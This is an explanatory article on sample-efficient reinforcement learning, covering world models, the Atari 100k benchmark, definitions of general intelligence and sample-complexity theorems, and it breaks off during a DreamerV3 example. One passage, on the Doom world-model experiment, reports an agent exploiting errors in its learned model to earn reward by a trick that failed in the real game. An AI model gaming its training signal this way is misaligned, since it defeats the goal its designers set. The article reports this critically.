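# Sample-efficient reinforcement learning and the step from narrow tasks to general competence

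## What sample efficiency and general competence mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The method has produced agents that beat champions at Go, but it usually takes an enormous amount of practice. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues noted in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) that some of the best methods of the time needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps, or weeks of continuous play, to learn Atari games that people pick up in minutes.

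Sample-efficient methods try to close that gap. Some researchers also hope these methods will help produce general competence. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) writes that a central challenge is to build generalist systems that learn from as little data as people do. This challenge combines two goals, learning quickly and being competent at many things, and work on one may not advance the other.

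### The vocabulary in one small game

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a simple game that illustrates most of the basic terms. A player at the foot of a playground slide can either rest or climb. Resting earns a small reward, say 1 point. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next step the player slides back down, whatever it does, and earns a larger reward, say 16 points. In the original game, the rewards also shrink over time.

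The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action from what it has observed. "Always rest" is one policy and "always climb" is another. To compare policies, we have to weigh points now against points later, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for γ times its full value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.95, resting forever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 points, while climbing and sliding forever is worth about 156. With γ = 0.05, resting is worth more, 1.05 points against 0.80, so an agent that discounts this heavily does better by its own standard if it stays at the bottom.

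A value function assigns a total of this kind to every situation. Under the climbing policy with γ = 0.95, the foot of the slide has a value of 156 and the top 164. With a good value function, the agent doesn't need to look far ahead, because it can see that a step that brings no immediate reward is still worth taking if it leads to a situation with a high value.

A model-free agent learns its values or its policy directly from the points it collects. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next observation and reward from the past and a chosen action. For the slide, the world model needs three rules: resting keeps the player at the foot and earns 1 point, climbing leads to the top and earns 0, and sliding leads back to the foot and earns 16. The agent can then run imagined rollouts, which are sequences of steps generated by the world model instead of the game, and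 find the better policy without using the slide again. The same principle applies in an Atari game, where the observation is a screen image and the world model is a large neural network that makes mistakes.

A sample is one step of real play, consisting of an observation, an action, and the reward and observation that follow. Sample efficiency is how few samples an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. An agent can learn every rule of the slide from three samples, so needing ten to climb reliably is a good result, while needing a thousand is a poor one.

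### A general algorithm is not a general agent

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a model-free method in which a neural network estimates the value of each available action from screen pixels. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and exceeded 75% of a professional human player's level in more than half of the games. DQN used the same network design and tuning settings for every game, and its only inputs were the pixels, the list of actions and the score.

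DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, so the common description of this result as one program that plays them all is misleading. The network that had learned Pong was no use at Breakout. Only the training method was general. In the terms of AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the training algorithm is the "intelligent system", and each game-specific network it produces is a "skill program", a frozen record of what the system learned about one task. The same caution applies to much of the later work. As Kim points out, DreamerV3, a well-known world-model method, keeps its settings fixed across very different domains but learns separate parameters in each.

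DeepMind's own researchers now make a similar distinction. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write that the earlier work showed AI could master any game, given a clear objective and enough training. They say that whether AI can deal with any game world as a person would is a fundamentally different question.

### Measuring speed: Atari 100k

Researchers compare learning speeds by giving agents the same amount of experience and comparing their scores. The most common limit comes from Kaiser and colleagues, who gave their world-model agent, SimPLe, about 100,000 actions per game. The exact figure was 102,400, and each action lasts four frames, so the agent played for 409,600 frames, or 114 minutes. Their test, now known as Atari 100k, covers 26 games. The usual Atari test allows 200 million frames, roughly 500 times as many.

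Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong model-free successor of DQN, beat random play within the two-hour budget. This excluded the games on which neither did, which are arguably the ones where fast learning would be most impressive.

Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers rescale them:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

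Human-normalized scores set random play at 0 and the reference human at 1. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the raw scores were 0.9 for random play, 30.0 for the human and 16.4 for SimPLe. SimPLe's normalized score was therefore (16.4 − 0.9) / (30.0 − 0.9) = 0.53. The same agent reached 1.94 on Crazy Climber and almost exactly 0 on Private Eye. The choice of reference human is also a convention. Kumaran and Hassabis used a professional games tester, while Kaiser and colleagues took an average human score from earlier work.

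With scores this uneven, the choice of summary statistic matters a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed that the mean and the median can both mislead badly. A few very high scores can dominate the mean, as when two methods in their analysis had normalized scores above 50 on a single game, James Bond. The median can hide failures, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. They recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores from all runs on all games and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs each, that means dropping 65 scores at either end and averaging the middle 130.

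They also trained each of five published Atari 100k methods 100 times, where most papers had reported three or five runs. Using so few runs shifted the median by amounts comparable to the claimed improvements, and estimating it precisely took roughly 50 to 100 runs. At least one published ranking probably had the methods in the wrong order. Small differences on Atari 100k from before 2021 therefore deserve little weight. The IQM has since become standard, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies it to altered versions of Atari games.

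The IQM is an imperfect measure of general competence. It discards the worst quarter of the results, so it cannot distinguish an agent that is mediocre on its weakest games from one that is hopeless on them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1.

### What the sample count leaves out

Learning speed is different from final skill. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, and another that earns 0.2 per step while it explores for 80 steps and then earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but the explorer overtakes it around step 640. Like the quick agent, SimPLe performed very well early on, at 100,000 steps. By 500,000 steps a standard model-free method had caught up, and SimPLe's final scores were mostly below those of the best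 model-free agents.

A sample-efficient method may still need a lot of computing. SimPLe took 102,400 real steps, then practised for 15.2 million steps inside its world model, about 150 for each real one. Each imagined frame took 32 milliseconds to generate, 80 times as long as the 0.4 milliseconds for a step of the actual game. At that rate, the imagined practice comes to more than five days of computing. Using more computing to save real steps makes sense where those steps are slow, dangerous or expensive, as with a physical robot, but on Atari it is only an exercise.

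Sample counts also leave out some of the experience behind a result, most clearly the runs used for tuning. SimPLe at first looked more sample-efficient than Rainbow on almost every game, even though SimPLe's creators had put considerable effort into tuning Rainbow. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for small budgets and it drew level, with each method ahead on 13 of the 26 games. The budget was still 100,000 steps, but the people choosing the settings had learned from many earlier runs, so the final agent benefited from steps that were not counted.

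The data can also depend on earlier training that the step count leaves out. Kim's study stays within the limit of 100,000 steps per game, but the expert agent that collected those steps had trained on hundreds of millions of steps of real play. This isn't a flaw in an experiment about the size of world models, but it would undermine a claim that an agent had learned the games in two hours. The same problem arises on a vastly larger scale when a language model plays a new game well after a few tries, because of the text it trained on.

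People also bring experience that goes uncounted. Kumaran and Hassabis observe that a newcomer learns Breakout quickly because anyone who has bounced a ball off a wall already understands most of it. Chollet separates what a person has learned in life from what evolution supplied. For the innate part, he relies on a theory from developmental psychology that infants start with assumptions about objects (they persist, and they do not pass through each other), agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Atari games are full of objects, agents and geometry, so "two hours of play" accurately describes a human's time at the console but leaves out much of their preparation.

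### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

Several different results get reported as progress towards general agents. With Breakout and Pong as the examples, they look like this:

| Achievement | What the agent trains on | What the test is |
|---|---|---|
| Learning one task fast | Breakout, on a small budget | Breakout |
| Generalization | Breakout | Breakout with the bricks rearranged or recoloured, with no further training |
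| Transfer | Breakout, then some Pong | Whether it learns Pong faster or better than an agent that never played Breakout |
| Performing many trained tasks | Breakout, Pong and others | The same games, with one set of parameters |

None of these guarantees another. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as an example of skill without generalization. If the rules of chess changed, they argue, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. A program could play 26 games just by storing 26 trained networks and detecting which one to use, which is why Kim and others require a generalist agent to have a single set of parameters. Even an agent that meets this requirement and plays 26 games well may need as many samples to learn a 27th as an agent starting from scratch.

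Transfer is the easiest to misread, because researchers often measure it by the number of samples an agent needs. An agent might learn Pong in fewer steps because its designers improved the algorithm or because it had already played Breakout. Only the second is transfer. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a Pong score alone, so they need a control agent that uses the same algorithm but has not played Breakout.

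### Two definitions of general intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with unlimited training data or by building in knowledge of the task. A measure of intelligence therefore has to control for prior knowledge, experience and what he calls generalization difficulty, meaning how far the test departs from the training.

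He defines that last term through program length. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length when the program gets t for free. Then

generalization difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

where the training solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations, and the test solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. If the training solution already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. If almost all of it needs rewriting, the difficulty is close to one.

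Atari 100k seems to capture only part of this definition. It limits experience, but the developers know the games in advance, nobody counts the tuning, and the agent is tested on the same game it trained on, so the generalization difficulty is presumably low. A better score may therefore not reflect greater intelligence in Chollet's sense.

His definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole sprawling notion comes down to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more worried about the tests built on the definition, the ARC-AGI puzzles, which may measure a knack for one class of puzzle. (The newest version consists of small games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people.)

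Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results instead: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, capped at 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest such description, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight and simple environments count most. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns nearly all its reward in one fairly complex environment. A crude agent that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Learning speed affects the score only indirectly, because a slow learner misses out on reward.

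Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. More fundamentally, Chollet thinks that there is no absolute scale, since human intelligence is itself a specialized product of evolution, and that a useful measure has to start from tasks that matter to people.

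The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because under either definition an agent that learns Breakout in half the time, and is otherwise unchanged, has barely become more intelligent. The question is whether a method that lets agents learn a single task from fewer samples also helps them cope with altered versions of the task, learn other tasks faster, or manage more tasks at once. A world model that captures how balls bounce might be useful in many games, but an agent that learns as much as it can from two hours of Breakout might still have learned only Breakout.

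The different kinds of evidence are hard to combine. Mathematical proofs are certain but concern idealized tasks. Fixed-budget tests on single games measure only learning speed. Experiments with altered games and transfer between games test directly whether learning carries over, but only for the changes and pairs of games that researchers chose. Experiments in meta-learning and open-ended training test whether practice on many tasks improves learning itself, within the family of tasks the designers supplied. Demonstrations of generalist agents show what is possible, often without a control that would explain why. Comparisons with people and studies of language models come closest to general competence, but they also leave the most prior experience uncounted.

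## Mathematical results on how much experience learning needs

Theorists prove how many samples are enough to learn a given kind of task, and how many any algorithm must have. The second kind of result limits how fast learning could ever be, which experiments comparing algorithms cannot establish. Some theorems also cover how useful old experience remains when the task changes, which matters more for general competence.

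The usual idealized task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action, possibly with some randomness. The playground slide is an MDP with two states, the foot and the top.

### The cost of a task without structure

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed a very simple model-based method. The learner tries every action in every state n times and records where each one led. It then computes the values as if the recorded frequencies were the true probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner can sample any state it likes without having to travel there, which is a generous assumption. With S states and A actions, the number of samples that is enough to estimate the value of every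 action to within ε is, up to constants and logarithms,

S × A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

For a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million samples, or 1,000 for each pair of state and action. Total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so ε = 1 is an error of 10% of the maximum. The 10 million figure is useful only for seeing how the number of samples scales. With the constants from the theorem and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 10 billion samples.

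The ε² appears because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. The (1 − γ)³ appears because roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps matter, and a small mistake about a transition can add error at each of them. A crude analysis gives the fourth power. Azar and colleagues reduced it to the third by showing that the randomness in a whole run of rewards is limited, so it cannot be at its maximum at every step.

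Azar and colleagues also gave a matching lower bound, the minimum number of samples that any algorithm needs. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 proof of that bound and prove a new lower bound for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair. They also prove that the simple method of recording and solving meets the new bound up to a constant factor, which leaves cleverer algorithms little room to improve on tasks of this kind.

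For their lower bound, Azar and colleagues used unusual tasks made of many small, separate pieces, each with its own unknown probability. Samples from one piece carry no information about any other, so the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of states. This is also why the formula cannot describe learning from pixels. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. At 10,000 samples per state, a learner that treated each image as a separate state would need around 10³⁴ samples. Atari screens are much larger, yet agents learn some of the games in 100,000 steps.

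Game-playing agents can learn from little experience only by exploiting structure, for example by treating a ball in one corner of the screen much like a ball in another. General competence depends on whether the structure they find also holds in other games.

### What small errors in a world model can cost

A world model that relies on structure will make some mistakes. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds how much these mistakes can distort the agent's estimates.

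Fix a policy. Let V(s) be its true value from state s, and V̂(s) its value according to the world model. Each is an immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtract one from the other and regroup, and the value error V̂(s) − V(s) is the sum of:

- the error in the predicted reward, which is at most ε_R;
- γ times the change in the average of V̂ when the model's next-state probabilities replace the true ones;
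- γ times the average value error at the true next state, which is at most γΔ if Δ is the largest value error anywhere.

To limit the change in the average, let ε_P be the model's total-variation error, the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. Values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. At worst, the model moves a share ε_P of the probability from the least valuable states to the most valuable ones, which changes the average by ε_P · R_max/(1 − γ). Adding everything up,

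Δ ≤ ε_R + γ · ε_P · R_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · R_max/(1 − γ)²

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly and is off by 1% on transitions, with R_max = 1. At γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is tolerable. At γ = 0.99, it is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

The bound is pessimistic, but a small error in a world model can still cause a large error in estimated value. For example, suppose a path pays 1 point per step and has a 1% chance at each step of dropping the agent into a pit, where it earns nothing ever again. With a discount factor of 0.99, a world model that misses the pit gives the path a value of 100, when the true value is about 50.

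An agent can limit compounding errors by imagining only a few steps at a time. With a 1% error per step, a 5-step rollout has at least a 95% chance of matching the real task, while a 100-step rollout has at least a 37% chance. Model-based policy optimization, introduced by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019, starts each imagined rollout from a state the agent has really visited and stops after a few steps, sometimes after one. The Dreamer agents imagine about 15 steps at a time. A learned value function then has to estimate the rewards after the cut-off, and it has errors of its own. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

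The lemma holds for every policy and every reward, so an accurate model of the transitions is useful for any goal in the same world. But ε_P is the largest error over all states, and an agent that has only pursued one goal may never have visited the states that another goal depends on.

### Reusing experience for new goals

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much experience an agent needs to prepare for every goal at once. The agent first explores an MDP in episodes of H steps without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and has to find a near-optimal policy from its stored data, with no further interaction.

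For each state in turn, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, then uses an existing reinforcement learning method to find policies that reach it. It then runs a random mixture of all these policies, records the transitions and estimates their probabilities. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, since a state that comes up once in a million episodes hardly affects any policy's total reward.

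The data can then be used for any number of reward functions. Collecting it takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, times a power of H, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the S². When the agent knows the reward in advance, it needs only about S·A/ε² episodes, again times a power of H. The extra factor of S arises because an agent that must prepare for any reward has to learn how likely each of the S possible next states is. With a known reward, it can learn just one number for each state and action, the average value of what comes next.

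In a world of 1,000 states, preparing for every reward therefore takes roughly as much experience as learning 1,000 rewards separately, so it is worthwhile only when there are many goals to learn. The fastest way to learn one task can also leave an agent poorly prepared for the next, because it saves samples by skipping whatever is irrelevant to the current reward.

The penalty shrinks or disappears when the environment has enough structure. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes an algorithm for environments where a short list of d known features captures what matters about each state and action. The amount of experience it needs grows with d³ instead of with the number of states. For linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of such features, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that learning is no harder when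 the agent explores without seeing rewards.

This theorem is the clearest formal case that experience can be reused, but it applies only if the transitions stay the same. An agent that has explored Breakout in this way could switch to a new goal, such as keeping the ball in play without breaking any bricks. The theorem doesn't cover a version with a faster ball, because that changes the transitions.

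### New worlds

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two kinds of change. The task g determines the rewards, and the environment e determines the transitions. The agent receives g as an input but has to work out what it needs to know about e from its observations.

Training on a limited number of environments creates a problem that faster learning doesn't solve. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in training, and a standard algorithm will learn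 to do that. In a new zoo, with a map drawn by someone else, the robot might read correctly only 80% of the time, so peeking would be better there even though it was worse in every training zoo.

A finite set of training levels is consistent with many possible worlds, and the agent doesn't know which of them it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial beliefs about possible worlds are accurate, a policy's expected score at test time is its average score over those worlds, with each world M weighted by its probability P(M | D) given the training data D. So even when the screen shows everything, the identity of the world is a hidden variable. Theorists call a task with hidden variables a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP because the variable is hidden by the agent's own lack of knowledge.

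They demonstrated the effect with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label, losing a point for each wrong answer, until it gets the label right. An agent trained with DQN kept repeating its first guess for a picture, even when that guess was wrong. A variant that moved on to its next most likely label did better on new pictures, although the two were equally good on the training pictures. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats a wrong answer forever loses 100 points, while one that works through a list of ten labels loses at most 9. If 15% of first guesses are wrong, the average loss is 15 points for the first agent and at most 1.35 for the second.

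An algorithm that masters the training zoos with half the samples only reaches the map-reading policy sooner. Training on more zoos helps, as does a training method that takes the uncertainty into account. Ghosh and colleagues approximated such a method with an ensemble of policies and improved scores on unseen levels of several games. Bayes-adaptive methods, which train agents to act well while they are still finding out which world they are in, address the same problem. The result also offers one explanation for why agents fail on altered versions of games they have mastered, though it cannot show how much it contributes to any particular failure.

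Moving on to the next label requires remembering the previous guess, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two mazes look identical at a certain junction, but the way out is left in one and right in the other. Any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the junction with different memory contents in each. For example, suppose every good agent passes the junction, a wrong turn loses 10 points, discounting is negligible and the agent is within 1 point of the optimum in each maze. The two distributions of memory contents then differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. An agent that reacts only to the current screen therefore cannot be good at both mazes, however many samples it has had.

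### Whether general agents need a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it can already reach many goals.

Their world is a finite MDP without rewards. The agent sees the full state, the rules never change, there are at least two actions, and every state can lead to every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a door and then opening it, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent doesn't randomize, and for every goal with up to n subgoals its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Under these assumptions, an outsider who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

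√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices. To find out how often a certain button opens a certain door, for example, we ask the agent to press it 100 times and achieve one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent must show with its first move which outcome it is aiming for, and a competent agent will usually choose the more likely one. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the entire world model without looking inside the agent.

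Agents don't need to know everything about their world. With the same n and δ, the estimate for a transition that happens once in 1,000 tries can be off by nearly half a percentage point, so the agent may not know that the transition ever happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only pursues goals one step ahead, even perfect behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities.

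The method was also tested on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models were accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The models improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to worlds they see only in part, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomize, choices between just two sequences of subgoals are enough. Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell, and the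 best strategy for the test goals is to move mostly at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. The result could also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that an experimenter can restart episodes, and recover a model of what the agent will observe.

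Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the premise that an agent is about equally competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent has no memory, does not randomize and is less than perfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some sufficiently long goal on which it falls short. They instead propose guarantees for individual transitions, which allow an agent's model to be accurate in some parts of its world and poor in others. This is surely more realistic, but the original proof only needs competence on a small set of simple goals, and the experiment suggests that being good on average may be enough. The procedure of Lu and colleagues also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known world but cannot uncover an unknown one.

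Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent trained without an explicit world model must still learn an implicit one. Their result concerns what the agent has learned by the end of training. It does not show how many samples the training took or whether the agent uses the model to plan.

The converse, that an agent with a good world model will be general, does not follow. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can have an accurate model and still plan badly. The model may also be accurate only in the situations that one particular game leads to. Even a perfect model of one world may not be enough if that world changes. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal in that world without knowing which one triggers the other, but this matters once someone disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier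 work by Richens and Everitt to conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

### From worst cases to real families of tasks

Without some assumption about how tasks are related, there is no reason to expect practice on one to help with another. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, formalize this. Suppose an agent has trained on ten levels, and the eleventh offers a choice between a left and a right door. For every possible world in which the left door is correct, there is another with the same first ten levels in which the right door is correct. If all these worlds are equally likely, every agent picks the correct door half the time, no matter what it has learned or how quickly. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids this result because it gives simple environments more weight, and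 any agent that generalizes benefits from some similar bias in the tasks it meets.

Real games are heavily biased in this way, since people design them for other people. The lower bounds don't account for this because they describe the hardest task in a very broad class. Theorists have tried to replace the number of states with a more informative measure. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers learners that choose from a given set of policies. It shows that a property of that set, called its spanning capacity, determines whether learning with a generative model is feasible. But spanning capacity is also a worst-case measure. Some tasks are much easier to explore than it suggests, and the same work proves that no algorithm can take advantage of this in general.

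"In general" means that there are tasks on which any such attempt fails, but Atari games may not be among them. No theorem yet measures how much Breakout and Pong have in common, or shows whether a neural network trained on one will learn what is useful for the other.

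## Single-game tests of agents that practise inside a learned model

Researchers use experiments to find out what a neural network can learn from two hours of a real game, because theory doesn't settle the question. The Atari 100k test came from work on agents that practise inside a world model, an idea almost three decades older than the test.

### From a maze to Atari

Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, summarized results with Dyna, a design from 1990. A Dyna agent records what each action did. It then alternates between real steps and hypothetical ones generated from that record, and learns from both in the same way. The version called Dyna-Q keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the value of taking action a in state x. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state y, it shifts the estimate by a fraction β of its error:

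Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β · (r + γ · (best Q in y) − Q(x, a))

Sutton tested a closely related version in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned only the last move before the goal on its first trip, the move before that on its second, and so on. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it worked out good moves for much of the maze by the middle of its second trip and usually found the shortest route by its fourth.

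Sutton also changed the maze after the agents had learned it. When he blocked the short route and opened a longer one, the agent from the first experiment earned almost no more reward, while two Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 steps. When he left the old route open and added a shortcut, the only agent to find it was one that received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time. The others' world models still had a wall where the shortcut now was, and nothing in their experience contradicted this.

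David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced Sutton's tables with neural networks. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), one network compresses each screen of a scene from the video game Doom into a short code. Another predicts the next code and whether the player is about to die, and a very small controller picks the actions. The controller learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside these predictions. In the real game it survived for 1,092 steps on average, above the 750 required to pass.

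An agent that practises this way can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the Doom experiment as an example. In some versions of the imagined game, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all, but this did not work in real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game more random, and therefore harder, so that such tricks became unreliable.

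Random play was enough to explore the Doom scene, but it doesn't get far in most Atari games. Kaiser and colleagues therefore trained their agent, SimPLe, in 15 rounds. Each round consisted of collecting 6,400 real steps, updating the world model and practising inside it. The imagined rollouts usually lasted 50 steps and began from a real screen. SimPLe's world model predicted every pixel, but in games like Pong the ball covers only a few of them. Kaiser and colleagues suspected that the background would outweigh the ball in training, and they found it crucial to stop training on any pixel that the model already predicted with more than 97% confidence.

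### How DreamerV3 works

The best-known successor is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe as a single algorithm for over 150 tasks. It imagines compact codes instead of screens. At each step of a game such as Breakout, its world model does the following:

1. An encoder turns the screen into a code z, a list of variables that each take one of a fixed set of values.
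2. A recurrent network updates a memory h from the previous memory, code and action. A single screen cannot show which way the ball is moving, but the memory can hold that information.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without the new screen.
4. Further networks use the memory and the code to predict the reward and whether the game continues, and to reconstruct the screen.

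Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss covers the reward, the end of the game and the reconstructed screen. The dynamics and representation losses both measure the difference between the code computed from the screen and the guess made without it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The dynamics loss moves the guess towards the code. The representation loss moves the code towards the guess, which trains the encoder to produce codes that are easy to predict. If the representation loss were too strong, the encoder could give every screen the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. DreamerV3 therefore gives this loss a small weight, and switches off both it and the dynamics loss whenever the divergence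 is below about 1.44 bits.

The agent learns to act from imagined rollouts. Each starts from a remembered situation. A network called the actor picks an action, the world model supplies the next code and reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. A second network, the critic, is the value function. For as long as the imagined game continues, the critic learns to predict the target

R_t = r_t + γ · (0.05 · v + 0.95 · R_{t+1})

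where r_t is the imagined reward, v is the critic's own estimate of what follows, and γ = 0.997. With a discount factor this close to 1, a steady stream of rewards has only about 4% of its value within the 15 imagined steps, and the critic has to estimate the rest. The actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic expected. A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps it exploring. In the real game, DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead at all and simply takes the actor's choice.

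Much of the engineering deals with scale. A reward may be 1 point in one game and thousands in another, and settings that suit one would normally fail in the other. DreamerV3 compresses large inputs with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which maps 1 to 0.7, 1,000 to 6.9 and 100,000 to 11.5. It predicts rewards and values by spreading probability over a set of bins spaced in a similar way. It also divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that the exploration bonus matters about equally in every task. If the gap is less than 1, the returns stay as they are, because magnifying them would mostly magnify noise. Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each helped on average, but often only on some of the tasks.

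The same settings work for Atari, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft, which saves a great deal of tuning, but the parameters are still trained separately for each task. Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for many domains to future work, although other researchers have since trained one on 26 Atari games.

One experiment with DreamerV3 bears on general competence. The researchers stopped either the reward and value predictions or the screen reconstruction from shaping the codes, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. Earlier agents had often relied on reward alone. A screen's appearance doesn't depend on the player's goal, so most of what DreamerV3 learns could in principle help with a different goal in the same game.

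### One real step, 1,920 imagined ones

Suppose a DreamerV3 agent is playing Breakout under the Atari 100k rules. It moves the paddle left, the ball bounces off the paddle, and a brick breaks. The agent stores this as one real sample.

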